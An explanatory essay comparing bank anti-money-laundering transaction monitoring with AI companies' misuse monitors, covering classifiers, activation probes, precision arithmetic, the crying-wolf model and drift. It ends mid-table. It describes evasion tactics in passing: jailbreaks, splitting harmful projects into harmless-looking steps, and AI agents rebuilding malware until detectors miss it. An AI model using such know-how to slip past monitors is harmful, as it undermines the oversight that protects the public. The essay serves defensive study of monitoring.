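# Keeping AI misuse monitors up to date: what bank transaction monitoring teaches

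## What do transaction monitors and AI misuse monitors do?

A misuse monitor is the software and people that an AI company uses to detect users trying to do harm with its models. For example, between December 2025 and August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, shut down attempts at cyberattacks, state surveillance, influence campaigns, weapons work and biological research, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026).

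Banks have done a comparable job for decades through transaction monitoring, in which software screens payments and accounts for signs of crime and people review what it flags. Its main target is money laundering, which means passing the proceeds of crime through accounts until they look like honest income. The international standards behind it come from the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 governments founded in 1989 and which issued its first recommendations in 1990. Member countries write these recommendations into national law. The law leaves banks some freedom in how they comply, but *The Future of Transaction Monitoring* (Redhead, 2021) found that most banks use much the same system.

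AI companies can learn from that record because, in both jobs, the people being monitored change their methods, so a monitor that worked last year may miss things now.

### One payment through a bank

Suppose a customer pays €12,000 in cash into an account on Monday and sends most of it abroad on Tuesday. In most banks, both transactions go through before the monitoring system checks them, because the bank sends it payment data in daily, weekly or monthly batches. Redhead found a small number of financial start-ups that check payments in real time and hold the suspicious ones.

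A rule is the simplest way to pick out the deposit. The Dutch Banking Association's *AI Machine learning in transaction monitoring* gives the example of a rule that raises an alert whenever a cash deposit exceeds €10,000. An alert is a case that the automated stage passes on for review. Many rules come from typologies, written descriptions of how a kind of crime is carried out and what traces it leaves.

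A rule like this also flags a restaurant that banks its weekly takings. Some banks therefore add behavioural models, which compare customers with their own past or with similar customers. Machine learning models combine many signals. A large cash deposit followed by a transfer to a high-risk country may be more telling than either event alone, and a model trained on past cases can learn that. Banks use these models to raise alerts directly, or to sort the alerts that the rules have raised and close the ones least likely to reveal suspicious activity.

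People take over from there. The largest banks have three levels of reviewers, as Redhead describes them:

- Level 1 removes the obvious false alarms. If the customer in the example has just sold a car, the case may end here.
- Level 2 checks whether there are real grounds for concern, and may contact the customer or another bank.
- Level 3 consists of experienced investigators, often from law enforcement or the military, who have more data and more time.

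If the bank is still suspicious after these checks, its money laundering reporting officer files a suspicious activity report (SAR) with the national financial intelligence unit, a government office that analyses such reports and passes the useful ones to the police. The threshold for reporting is fairly low. Dutch banks, for instance, must report when they cannot reasonably exclude money laundering or terrorist financing, and the Dutch Banking Association stresses that a human analyst makes that decision. Among countries with a fixed filing deadline, Redhead found a range from three days in Australia and Russia to 30 days in the United States, Canada and Mexico.

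The international recommendations require the bank to report a suspicious payment, but not to stop it. The €12,000 may have left the account long before anyone files a report. The bank still controls its relationship with the customer, so it can watch the account more closely or shut it.

### One conversation through an AI company

Suppose a user asks an AI model for help breaking into a company's network. The AI company has an advantage over the bank because it produces the answer itself and can withhold it. The model is trained to refuse harmful requests, which is the first obstacle. The misuse monitor is a separate layer for cases where the model would have complied.

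OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes such a layer for biological, chemical and cyber risks. It uses classifiers, which are models that estimate how likely an input, output or account is to belong to a category such as weapons misuse. A fast classifier first checks whether a message touches on one of the risky subjects. If it does, a slower model, trained to reason about safety policy, classifies the response using a written taxonomy of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. For higher-risk uses, detectors also monitor the model's internal activity while it generates text. If the pattern suggests that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text on the user's screen until a second check blocks the answer or lets it continue.

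A company can also scan conversations after they have ended. This offline scanning is the part of misuse monitoring that most resembles bank monitoring. Because no user is waiting for an answer, the company can use larger and slower classifiers. AI companies differ on how useful they find it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists offline detection among the company's main layers of defence against cyber misuse. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) says the company has de-emphasised it for chemical and biological weapons because the results were not "actionable enough to prioritize", and that it relies instead on classifiers that block in real time.

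When an account shows enough warning signs, OpenAI may send it to a deeper automated review and sometimes to a human. The company can then add monitoring, make the model refuse more requests, cut off access to the most advanced biological or cyber capabilities, or suspend or ban the account. Human reviewers therefore play a smaller role than in a bank, where they decide on every report.

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a day. Users appealed 398,000 of these bans, and Anthropic reversed 42,000. The total is a poor measure of misuse as this report defines it, because it includes accounts that broke other terms or came from unsupported regions.

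The last possible step is a report to the authorities. This is routine in one area, child sexual exploitation. In the same six months, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the US clearing house for such cases. Most came from matching uploaded files against fingerprints of known material, and about 2,000 came from a classifier used to find material that nobody has catalogued yet.

For threats of violence, the companies have used more discretion. OpenAI told Canada's AI minister in a letter that its automated system had detected one ChatGPT account in June 2025. Human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the company's policies and whether to tell the police. They banned the account but did not tell the police, because they saw no "credible and imminent planning". Canadian police allege that about eight months later the account's owner killed eight people and injured about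 25 in the town of Tumbler Ridge, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI has since promised to notify the police of threats even when the user names no target or time, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will notify authorities of credible threats*.

No one can know whether a referral would have prevented the attack. The detector and the handover to human reviewers both worked in this case. The information did not reach the police because OpenAI had set itself a threshold for reporting that was much higher than the suspicion that obliges a bank to file a report.

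### How the AI detectors work

Text classifiers read what the user and the model write. Anthropic uses versions of Claude for this, with either special instructions or extra training, and can run several at once, each looking for a different kind of harm. A language model can take context into account, which matters when the same question could come from an attacker or from someone defending a network. The drawback is that a second model has to read everything the first one reads and writes, which takes more computation and may make the user wait.

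Probes avoid most of that computation. As a language model processes each token (a word or part of a word), it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier trained to recognise harmful requests or answers from those numbers. Because the main model has already computed the activations, a probe can score every token as it comes. But activation patterns differ from model to model, so OpenAI has to train and tune its probes separately for each one.

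Account-level analysis examines an account's conversations together, because a user can split a harmful project into steps that each look permissible, leaving little evidence in any single message. OpenAI gives its monitors a wider view of accounts it considers high-risk. Business customers who build products on its models can also label their traffic by end user, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole product.

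Probes have improved quickly. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes the Iris Cyber Probe, which the AI company Reflection AI built for its own language model, Beam. The probe has only about 350,000 adjustable parameters. For each token, it takes the activations at one layer of Beam, compresses them to 64 numbers and uses these to update a running memory of the conversation. It then outputs a harm score between 0 and 1. Because of the memory, the score for a command such as "delete these files" can depend on what the user said earlier.

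The researchers trained the probe on about 52,000 conversations, many of them long sessions in which an AI agent uses software tools. Some conversations came from real use, some from outside vendors, and some from an automated attacker that the team built to get models to do harmful work. They divided each conversation into chunks, each a single request, action or explanation. A language model then labelled over a million chunks as harmful or harmless by answering a fixed set of policy questions. "Harmful" in the results therefore means labelled harmful by that model.

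They then compared the probe with a text monitor. The text monitor was Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model, which they gave the cyber policy and asked to score each chunk. They set both detectors to flag at most 5% of the harmless conversations in a validation set. On separate test conversations, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks and the text monitor caught 72.7%. Running the probe on an extra graphics processor slowed Beam's output by 0.6%.

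This is a strong result, but it is narrower than it looks from the two headline numbers. The probe also flagged more harmless chunks in the test, 10.8% against 7.2%, so some of its lead came from flagging more readily. Most of these false flags fell in conversations that contained harm elsewhere, and many looked harmful after all when the researchers inspected them by hand. When the task is only to tell whether a conversation contains any harm, the text monitor does nearly as well as the probe, at 92.6% against 94.1%. The probe's main advantage is in finding where the harm is, which matters a great deal to a company that wants to block one answer and let the rest of the session go on, but much less to one deciding which accounts to review. On short, isolated requests, the text monitors did better than the probe when the researchers allowed few false alarms.

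### Four measures and an example

A limit of 5% on false alarms may sound strict. Whether it is depends on how much misuse there is to find, and to see this one needs four terms:

- The **base rate** is the share of all traffic that is truly misuse.
- **Recall** is the share of true misuse that the monitor catches.
- The **false positive rate** is the share of harmless traffic that the monitor flags.
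- **Precision** is the share of alerts that are true misuse.

Suppose an AI company has 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 are misuse, a base rate of 1 in 100,000. Suppose also that its monitor has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. These figures are made up, but not absurd. At its strictest reported setting, the Iris probe flagged 0.09% of a set of ordinary coding sessions, though it caught only 80% of the harmful conversations in the main test.

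| | Misuse | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | about 10,000 | about 10,090 |
| Not flagged | 10 | about 9,989,900 | about 9,989,910 |
| Total | 100 | 9,999,900 | 10,000,000 |

The monitor catches 90 of the 100 cases, but it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the nearly 10 million others, which produces about 10,000 false alerts. Precision is 90 divided by 10,090, or about 0.9%, so a reviewer would have to go through about 112 alerts to find one real case.

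In general, with base rate *b*, recall *r* and false positive rate *f*:

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

When misuse is this rare, false alerts far outnumber real ones, so better recall hardly helps precision. A monitor that caught all 100 cases would have a precision of only 1%. With recall unchanged, cutting the false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.01% would raise precision to about 8%. For half of all alerts to be real, the monitor could flag only about one harmless conversation in 111,000. At a false positive rate of 5%, the company would get half a million false alerts every day.

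It makes sense, then, that banks and AI companies both monitor in stages. Suppose a second check in the example dismisses 99% of the false alerts and keeps 95% of the true ones. Reviewers then receive about 100 false alerts and 85 or 86 true ones, and precision rises to 46%. But each stage also loses some real cases. Recall for the whole system falls from 90% to 85.5%, and it falls further if tired or hurried reviewers close true alerts by mistake.

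Banks face the same problem, since money laundering is also a small part of a very large flow of transactions. Their opponents also adapt. The Dutch Banking Association notes that criminals keep changing their methods to avoid detection, and AI companies keep facing new jailbreaks, which are inputs built to make a model give help that its safeguards should prevent. While testing Astra for release, OpenAI found additional jailbreaks that drew out help with cyberattacks. The two tasks differ in important ways; for example, an AI company can block an answer before the user sees it. But in both tasks, nobody reports the cases the monitor misses. A victim of card fraud notices the missing money and calls the bank, but a money launderer whose payment went through has no reason to report it, and neither does someone who got a model to help with an attack. A bank can therefore calculate its monitor's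 precision from reviewers' decisions on the alerts, but it can only estimate recall, for instance by investigating a sample of cases that raised no alert. If the number of true alerts drops from one year to the next, the bank can't tell from the count alone whether there is less crime or the monitor has got worse.

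## Has transaction monitoring worked, and how far does its record apply to AI?

Nobody can count the laundering that banks miss, so researchers have to judge the system by things they can measure, such as how many reports banks file, how often the police use them, how much criminal money the authorities seize and what the system costs. These figures are less informative than recall (the share of laundering that is caught) would be, and several come from organisations with a stake in how the system is judged.

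### What happens to the reports

American financial businesses filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports (SARs) in fiscal year 2025, up from 4.3 million three years earlier, according to the *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) from FinCEN, the US financial intelligence unit. They also filed 21.5 million currency transaction reports, which a business must file whenever a customer moves more than $10,000 in cash in a day, whether or not the transaction seems suspicious.

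The most detailed figures from inside banks are in the Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*, a 2018 survey of 19 American banks with assets from about $50 billion to over $500 billion. In 2017 the banks reviewed some 16 million alerts and filed over 640,000 suspicious activity reports (SARs), or about one for every 25 alerts. Law enforcement followed up with questions about a median of 4% of the SARs. If both ratios are typical, bank staff review about 625 alerts for each SAR that law enforcement asks about. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Money Laundering Risks in the Banking System* (2023) reports a common belief that over 98% of the alerts from rule-based systems are false.

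The 4% probably understates how much the police use the reports. It comes only from banks that track inquiries, and it leaves out investigators who find what they need in FinCEN's database and so have no need to call the bank. Investigators and other authorised users ran 63.9 million searches of the database in fiscal 2025.

The usual figure for Europe comes from *From Suspicion to Action*, a report by the EU police agency Europol that TaxLive summarised. EU countries received almost a million reports in 2014 and investigated only about 10% of them further, a share that had hardly changed since 2006. Over 65% of the reports went to the United Kingdom and the Netherlands, so the average is a poor guide to the other countries. It also isn't directly comparable with the American 4%, because an authority can investigate a report without asking the bank about it.

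*Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, found that law enforcement had opened only about 5.4% of the cash reports from 2014 to 2023 through FinCEN's portal. The Treasury set the $10,000 reporting threshold in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. With a threshold of about $72,900, the 2023 equivalent, businesses would have filed at least 90% fewer of these reports. Rising prices, not criminals, caused this problem by bringing more and more ordinary payments under the rule.

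Estimates of the cost vary widely. The 19 banks in the survey employed over 14,000 people and spent about $2.4 billion on complying with the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law in this area. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020) examined 11 banks and put their direct costs in 2018 at between $14,000 and $21 million. These costs were about 2% of operating expenses at each of the three smallest banks and under 1% at each of the three largest. Anthony's *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations* (2026) cites an industry-wide estimate of $59 billion a year, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. It is almost 25 times what the 19 large banks reported in total. The time that one SAR takes is also disputed. FinCEN estimated 1.98 hours, while banks told the Bank Policy Institute that it was 21.41 hours, according to Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity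 Report*.

### Does it reduce crime?

Ronald Pol thinks anti-money laundering policy hardly works. The subtitle of his *Anti-money laundering* (2020) asks whether it is "the world's least effective policy experiment". He estimates, in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), that the authorities intercept about $3 billion of some $3 trillion in criminal funds each year, or 0.1%. Compliance costs businesses more than $300 billion, which is over $100 for every dollar the authorities recover.

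The seizure rate is low even allowing for uncertainty about how much criminal money there is. In the abstract reprinted in Climateer Investing's *Anti-money laundering* (2021), Pol acknowledges that the data are "poorly validated", and the United Nations puts laundering at 2–5% of world output. But if criminals had only half as much money as Pol thinks and the authorities seized twice as much, the share seized would still be only 0.4%.

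The better reply is that seizures are the wrong measure of success, because a system that deterred every launderer from using banks would seize nothing. *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?* (dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022) presents a simple model of this deterrence, in which a person launders money only if the gain exceeds the extra punishment they can expect for it. When banks are better at telling guilty customers from innocent ones, that extra punishment is larger and fewer people try.

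Launderers do seem to face a real cost. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) cites estimates that professional launderers charge 5–15% of the amount they launder. That is at least 50 times the share that Pol says the authorities seize, and criminals would hardly pay it if moving dirty money were easy. Bank monitoring doesn't account for the whole fee, though, because criminals would want to hide their money from the police and the tax authorities anyway. Some of the deterrence also just moves laundering elsewhere. The University of Colorado Boulder (2026) describes research, co-written by the economist Alessandro Peri, on how rules against laundering in one part of the world can cause it to take hold in others.

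The system's defenders also point to the use of reports in investigations that have already begun, and the evidence for this is fairly good. GAO surveyed a representative sample of staff at six federal law enforcement agencies and found that more than 72% had used bank reports between 2015 and 2018. These staff most often found the reports useful for identifying new subjects or expanding a case they already had.

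Official figures on how cases begin are more modest. Only 11.7% of the investigations that the US tax agency's criminal investigation unit opened in fiscal 2025 started from a bank report of any kind, although the unit's head calls the data "often the first signal that something isn't right" in a statement from the IRS (2026). Almost 89% had such a report on file about the main subject. But businesses file over 26 million SARs and cash reports a year, so many people who handle a lot of cash will have one on file whether or not they have done anything wrong. To judge what the reports contribute, one would need to know how often similar people whom nobody suspects also have one.

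Anthony, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, draws a harsher conclusion from the same data. He compares about 275 investigations with 28.7 million reports, which is unfair because every agency uses the reports but the investigations come from only one. The 275 is also an estimate that assumes a total of 2,631 tax investigations. It matches the number that would have started from a SAR, and adding the other types of report gives about 308. His main argument doesn't depend on the number. If most reports help only after the police already suspect someone, he asks why the police shouldn't have to get a warrant for that person's records. One answer is that investigators need to know which bank to ask, and they can find out by searching a database of reports. This is a real benefit, but a smaller one than discovering crimes that nobody knew about.

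We would know more about whether transaction monitoring works if the US government kept better records. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) found no comprehensive data across agencies on the outcomes of money laundering investigations. The Justice Department was working on this through a task force programme, which it closed in 2025. In FinCEN's own survey, 91% of users find the data valuable, but FinCEN warns that response rates were low, and GAO put them between 2% and 10% for 2018 to 2022. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) adds that agencies usually don't track whether a report was useful, so FinCEN can't tell banks which of their reports helped. Judge and Kashyap (2024) call public and academic debate on the whole regime "extremely limited".

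On this evidence, the reports are more useful as an archive for investigators to search than as alerts. Takáts offers an explanation for why they might fail as alerts.

### The crying wolf model

Takáts starts from a lopsided incentive. The authorities fine banks for failing to report laundering, but not for reporting harmless payments. Baer, in *Testimony of Greg Baer*, a statement to the US Senate, compared the position of banks to that of police officers who face suspension mostly for tickets they fail to write. Takáts's model works out what a rational bank does in this position. It follows a single payment:

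1. The payment has a small chance of being laundering.
2. The bank decides whether to pay for monitoring. If it does, it receives a signal, high or low, which is right more often than not.
3. The bank decides whether to file a report, which costs staff time. The government sees only whether there is a report. It doesn't see the signal.
4. The government decides how hard to investigate, and this determines its chance of finding out the truth.
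5. If it proves laundering in a payment that the bank did not report, it fines the bank.

Now consider a bank that has received a low signal. The payment is probably harmless, but the bank can't be sure. Let *q* be the remaining chance of laundering, *I* the chance that the government investigates successfully without a report, *F* the fine and *c* the cost of a report. The bank files a report anyway when

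*q* × *I* × *F* > *c*

A made-up example shows how a larger fine can lead a bank to report payments it believes are innocent. Suppose that 1% of payments are laundering, the bank's monitoring classifies payments correctly 90% of the time, and each report costs the bank $50. Suppose also that, when reports are informative, the government has a 1% chance of uncovering laundering that the bank did not report. If monitoring classifies a payment as innocent, there is still about a 0.11% chance that it is laundering. With a fine of $1 million, not reporting the payment costs the bank about $11 on average, which is less than the cost of a report, so the bank doesn't report it. With a fine of $10 million, the average cost rises to about $112, so the bank does.

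| Fine for a missed case | What the bank does | Payments it reports | Laundering the government proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | Does not monitor | 0% | 9% |
| About $170,000 to $4.5 million | Reports only high signals | 11% | 67% |
| Above $4.5 million | Reports everything | 100% | 9% |

The percentages in the last column are far too high for the real world, where no government could investigate 9% of all payments. The important result is that the first and last rows are the same. When the bank reports selectively, the government can concentrate on the 11% of payments where laundering is most likely. If the bank reports everything, a reported payment is no more likely to be laundering than one picked at random, so the government has to spread its effort thinly again. Society is then worse off than with no fines at all, because it has also paid for the monitoring and paperwork.

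Takáts therefore recommends lower fines, a period in which banks with good reporting cannot be fined, and a fee for each report, since every needless report makes the others less useful. He also argues that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful, because a government that cares more about a crime will investigate it harder. That already raises the bank's chance of a fine, and raising the fine as well can push the bank into reporting everything.

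The result depends on a few assumptions. The most doubtful is that the government learns nothing from a report except that it exists. Real SARs contain a written account, and investigators can search them by name, so a useless report about one customer does little harm to an investigator looking up another. The model fits best where someone has to read the reports as they arrive and choose which to pursue. Takáts also assumes that nobody can later check what the bank knew when it decided, and that a false report costs the bank nothing beyond the filing. In practice, false reports can also lose the bank customers and damage its reputation.

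Takáts's evidence comes from the United States around 2000. Total fines and restitution for laundering rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001. SARs from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year from 1997 to 2000 and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. Money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined, although estimates of the volume of laundering were stable. In 2005 FinCEN warned of "defensive filing", in which banks file reports to protect themselves, whether or not they suspect anything. This fits the model, but Takáts himself calls the evidence scattered, and it covers one country over a few years that included the attacks of September 11, 2001, which changed what American investigators worked on.

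Later evidence from Italy is more careful but mixed. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared changes in reporting at banks that inspectors had visited with changes at other banks. Inspections led to more reports, especially when the authority took further action. The increase was not limited to low-quality reports, which counts against the "crying wolf" theory that pressure leads banks to file reports of little value.

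dalla Pellegrina and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about a 2009 reform, which told Italian banks to rely on their own judgement of risk more than on standard criteria. Dismissed reports rose from 7.5% of those that the authorities analysed in 2008 to 20.7% in 2009, then fell to 4% by 2011. The researchers read the rise as crying wolf and credit the fall to a new computer system at the financial intelligence unit. That may be so, but a faster system explains a shorter queue better than it explains why analysts dismissed a smaller share of what they read. The paper also infers that banks missed fewer cases, but it takes this from its model, as it had no data on misses.

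Pressure does seem to produce more reports, but whether it makes them worse probably depends on the kind of pressure and on what the authorities do with the reports. Defensive filing has not gone away. In 2026 an attorney at Adams & Reese described many SARs as based on conduct that was unusual but lawful. Yet when GAO asked law enforcement agencies about doubling the dollar thresholds for reports, which would have cut SARs by 21% in 2018, they generally worried about losing information. This suggests that the extra reports have some value, although the agencies don't pay for them and so may want to keep even those of little use.

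### Where AI misuse differs

The low seizure rate is the most discouraging part of the banking record, but it is also the part that applies least to AI. A bank's report usually has to pass through a financial intelligence unit, a police force and a court before a criminal loses any money, and cases drop out along the way. An AI company can withhold an answer immediately, which makes a correct detection much more useful.

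Blocking also weakens the incentive to raise false alarms. A needless block annoys a customer, who may go to a competitor, whereas a needless SAR only takes up some of a bank's staff time. The risk of losing customers works much like the reporting fee that Takáts proposes. But a blocked user learns at once that the monitor has flagged something. Takáts explains that lawmakers left the word "suspicious" vague partly to keep launderers guessing, and a company that blocks in real time gives up some of that advantage. People who misuse AI can adapt faster than launderers do, so the banking lesson applies more strongly on this point.

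Another advantage for AI companies is that they see the content of a request. Banks get so many false alerts partly because a payment shows little beyond the amount and the parties, so €12,000 from selling drugs looks the same as €12,000 from selling a car. A request for help with a pathogen shows its subject, so at the same base rate an AI company should be able to achieve better precision than a bank. The banks' ratio of 25 alerts to one report therefore can't be used to predict an AI company's ratio. However, the content doesn't establish who is asking or why, and the company rarely sees what the user does with the answer.

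Conversations with an AI are also more private than bank transactions, because they can expose intimate thoughts. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025) notes that the US Supreme Court upheld rules requiring banks to keep records in 1974, partly because the rules covered specific kinds of transaction and gave the government no direct access without legal process. In more recent cases, the courts have given digital data stronger protection. A law that applied similar rules to every AI conversation might therefore fail in court.

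However, the worst cases matter more in AI misuse than in money laundering. Laundering does its harm through many payments, so no single missed payment matters much, and a bank that stops a tenth more laundering does roughly a tenth more good. One biological attack could do more harm than all the other misuse an AI company ever sees, so a monitor that catches 90% of cases might be excellent for a bank but unacceptable for an AI company.

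The comparable task for banks is spotting terrorist financing, where the sums are tiny. The September 11 attackers moved about half a million dollars. In fiscal 2025, 15.1% of the FBI's active investigations into international terrorism had links to suspicious activity reports or cash reports, compared with 38.8% for complex financial crime and 47.6% for organised drug crime. A link doesn't mean that a report uncovered the crime, and the terrorism figure may be lower simply because those cases involve less money. Still, we can't assume from these figures that a system built around common crimes will also find rare and much more harmful ones.

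Because the stakes are high, lawmakers are also tempted to punish every miss severely, so the crying wolf lesson applies more strongly to AI. If AI companies respond by sending the police every conversation that mentions a virus, the dangerous one will be harder to find. Because catastrophes are rare, years may pass before anyone notices that the reports have become useless.

AI models also change more than the products banks monitor. A bank transfer does much the same thing today as it did 20 years ago, although criminals find new ways to use it. A new AI model may be able to help with attacks that its predecessor could not, so the same request from the same user can carry a different risk. The cash threshold became badly outdated over 50 years of inflation, whereas a threshold for an AI classifier could become outdated with the next model release. Keeping rules current therefore matters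 even more for AI than for banking, and banks' own timetables for updating them are probably too slow to copy.

Users can also leave. A person banned by one company can switch to another or use several at once, as de Mello Barreto points out. They can also run an open-weight model, which anybody can download and use on their own computer, where no company monitors the conversations. Launderers also move, to cash, informal money-transfer networks or countries with weaker rules, but most eventually want to spend their money in the legal economy, which brings them back towards a bank. Someone with a downloaded model never has to return to a monitored service, so the lesson about displacement applies more strongly to AI. Even a perfect misuse monitor protects only against what its own company's models can do that freely available ones cannot, and that advantage shrinks whenever a better open-weight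 model appears.

The last difference is that the law requires banks to monitor and report. De Mello Barreto found in March 2025 that American AI companies could pass on threats in an emergency but had no clear obligation to do so. For now, this makes excessive reporting a smaller worry than failing to report. OpenAI made the second error when it decided not to tell the police about the Tumbler Ridge account, a decision that did not put it at risk of a fine. In Takáts's model, AI companies are near the top row of the table, where penalties are too low to make anyone monitor, but they have their own reasons to monitor, such as their reputation.

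Lawmakers who want to change this could make things worse if they require AI companies to report misuse but not to look for it. US law sets such a rule for online services that find child sexual abuse material. De Mello Barreto warns that a similar rule for AI misuse might discourage monitoring, because a company that doesn't look has nothing to report. It could even move its models onto users' own devices, where it would not see the conversations.

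## Why does a monitor that once worked start to miss things?

Developers build a monitor from past cases, and it works as long as new cases resemble them. If the traffic changes, the monitor can get worse even though its software is the same. To fix it, a bank or AI company needs to know what kind of change occurred, because a surge of unusual but honest customers requires a different fix than a new kind of crime.

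Some notation from probability helps to keep the possibilities apart. Let *x* be everything the monitor receives about a case, such as the amount and destination of a payment or the text of a conversation. Let *y* be the truth about that case, either misuse or harmless. Three quantities can then move:

- P(*x*), how common each kind of traffic is
- P(*y*), how common misuse is (the base rate)
- P(*y*|*x*), the chance that a case is misuse, given what the monitor received about it

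### Changes in traffic, in crime and in what a trace means

P(*x*) changes whenever ordinary customers change their habits. In *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues give the example of holidays, when cardholders buy more and buy differently. A monitor tuned in October may therefore flag many honest shoppers in December. An AI company would have similar trouble if many novelists signed up. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) found that one safety classifier scored 62% of a set of creative-writing prompts as unsafe, although they came from a collection meant to be harmless. New kinds of traffic can cause misses as well as false alerts, because a classifier learns only from its training data and is less reliable on anything unlike it.

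P(*y*) changes when misuse becomes more or less common. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tested several classifiers on ten months of European card payments, assuming that investigators could check 100 cards a day. All the classifiers were most precise in February 2015, the month with the most fraudulent cards, and did poorly in October 2014, the month with the fewest. Precision was higher in February because there was more fraud to find, but somebody comparing the two months might have concluded that the software had improved.

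The same thing would happen to the AI company in the earlier example, which had 100 cases of misuse among 10 million conversations a day. If misuse doubles to 200 cases and nothing else changes, the number of missed cases doubles from 10 to 20. But precision, which is the measure the company can calculate, rises from 0.9% to about 1.8%, so the monitor appears to have improved.

P(*y*|*x*) changes when the same trace starts to mean something different. For example, a $10,000 cash payment looks the same to a bank as it did when the US Treasury set its reporting threshold, but 50 years of inflation have made it weaker evidence of crime.

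Technical skill is a newer example. Investigators used to take a sophisticated cyberattack as a sign that a well-funded group, perhaps a government, was behind it. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal", because AI lets individuals run campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. Anthropic came to a similar conclusion after analyzing 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It found that high-risk users now differ from low-risk ones in how they orchestrate an attack, rather than in how skilled they are. The company has updated its classifiers and probes to reflect this.

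Strictly speaking, concept drift means a change in P(*y*|*x*), though Dal Pozzolo and colleagues, like many researchers, use the term for changes in traffic as well. The three quantities are also connected. By Bayes' rule,

P(*y*|*x*) = P(*x*|*y*) × P(*y*) / P(*x*)

so if misuse becomes more common but looks the same as before, every suspicious trace becomes somewhat stronger evidence of misuse. A threshold that made sense at the old base rate may then be too lenient.

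### Opponents who react and policies that move

Criminals change their methods in response to monitoring. A launderer who learns that cash deposits above €10,000 raise an alert can make smaller ones. The rule then mainly flags launderers who haven't heard of it and innocent customers. In card fraud detection, investigators write many of the scoring rules by hand, and Dal Pozzolo and colleagues point out that such rules can detect only the strategies investigators have already discovered.

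Reactions of this kind harm a monitor more than other changes in traffic do. A new trend among ordinary users may happen to make the monitor better or worse, but opponents try things until something works and then keep doing it, so the changes they settle on make the monitor worse.

AI has made this cycle faster. Anthropic's 2026 report describes an espionage group, apparently linked to the Russian state, that used AI agents to check whether security products detected its malware. When a product did, the agents rebuilt the malware and tried again until nothing detected it. Defenders used to gain time with each new detection because attackers had to write new tools. These products were ordinary security software, not Anthropic's misuse monitor, but the same applies to any detector whose verdicts attackers can observe.

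The remaining cause is that the people who define misuse can change the definition. In October 2001, shortly after the September 11 attacks, the Financial Action Task Force extended its standards from money laundering to terrorist financing. Launderers try to make criminal money look legitimate, whereas someone who funds terrorism may use an honest salary. Banks had designed their monitoring to find money from suspicious sources. Now they also had to consider where money was going, and to report some payments that they had previously been right to let through.

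AI companies are adding categories faster than that. Anthropic's September 2026 report sorts its cases into seven kinds of harm: cyberattacks, influence campaigns, fraud, surveillance, biological misuse, work on conventional weapons, and distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers. The company's three threat reports from 2025 covered a narrower range. The March report described an influence campaign for hire, along with some hacking and fraud. The August report (Anthropic, 2025) covered cybercrime and fraud, including a romance scam bot, a shop for stolen card details and services that produce synthetic identities. The November report described a hacking campaign by a suspected state-sponsored group. Surveillance, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation are new headings.

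These kinds of misuse may have begun before 2026. Anthropic selects its most notable and novel cases and warns that they aren't typical. The list may have grown because the models can do more, more people use them, or the company's investigators now look for more things. Which explanation is right makes little difference to the monitor's performance. A classifier trained to recognise cyberattacks may have excellent recall for them and still miss almost all misuse in biology.

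When a company redraws a category, some of its old training data becomes wrong, even though no user has changed their behaviour. Distillation is the clearest example. Each request may be an ordinary question about coding or mathematics, and the harm, as the company defines it, lies in what somebody does with thousands of answers. Before the company had this category, a reviewer would have labelled these conversations harmless, which was correct under the policy at the time. A classifier trained on those labels learns to let similar conversations through.

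### How quickly a jailbreak detector decays

Researchers need dated examples to measure decay, and most collections of jailbreaks don't include dates. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) provides a dated set from February to December 2023, with 19,650 harmless requests that real people sent to a chatbot and about 3,900 jailbreaks.

Most of the jailbreaks have partly simulated dates. About 900 came from online forums, and the researchers checked them by hand. The other 3,000 came from 76 templates on a website where users voted for the jailbreaks that worked. For each day, the researchers drew ten templates at random. Half the time they favoured the templates with the most votes, which a novice would probably find first, and half the time those gaining votes fastest, which an experienced user might prefer. They then combined nearly all the jailbreaks with harmful requests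 from other datasets.

The researchers trained a detector, a language model with 3 billion parameters, on the first month of data and did not update it afterward. Over the next nine months its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%, making a jailbreak about 27 times as likely to get past it. A company looking only at recall might not have worried, because the detector still caught more than 94% of jailbreaks at the end.

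They also retrained the detector every week, in two ways. In one, it learned from the true label of every request, which in practice would require people to read all the traffic. In the other, it labelled the new week's traffic itself and then trained on those labels as if they were correct. The table gives the share of jailbreaks that each version caught over the whole period, with the threshold set to flag either 1% or 0.1% of harmless requests.

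| Detector | Caught at 1% false positives | Caught at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Trained once, on the first month | 98.0% | 95.8% |
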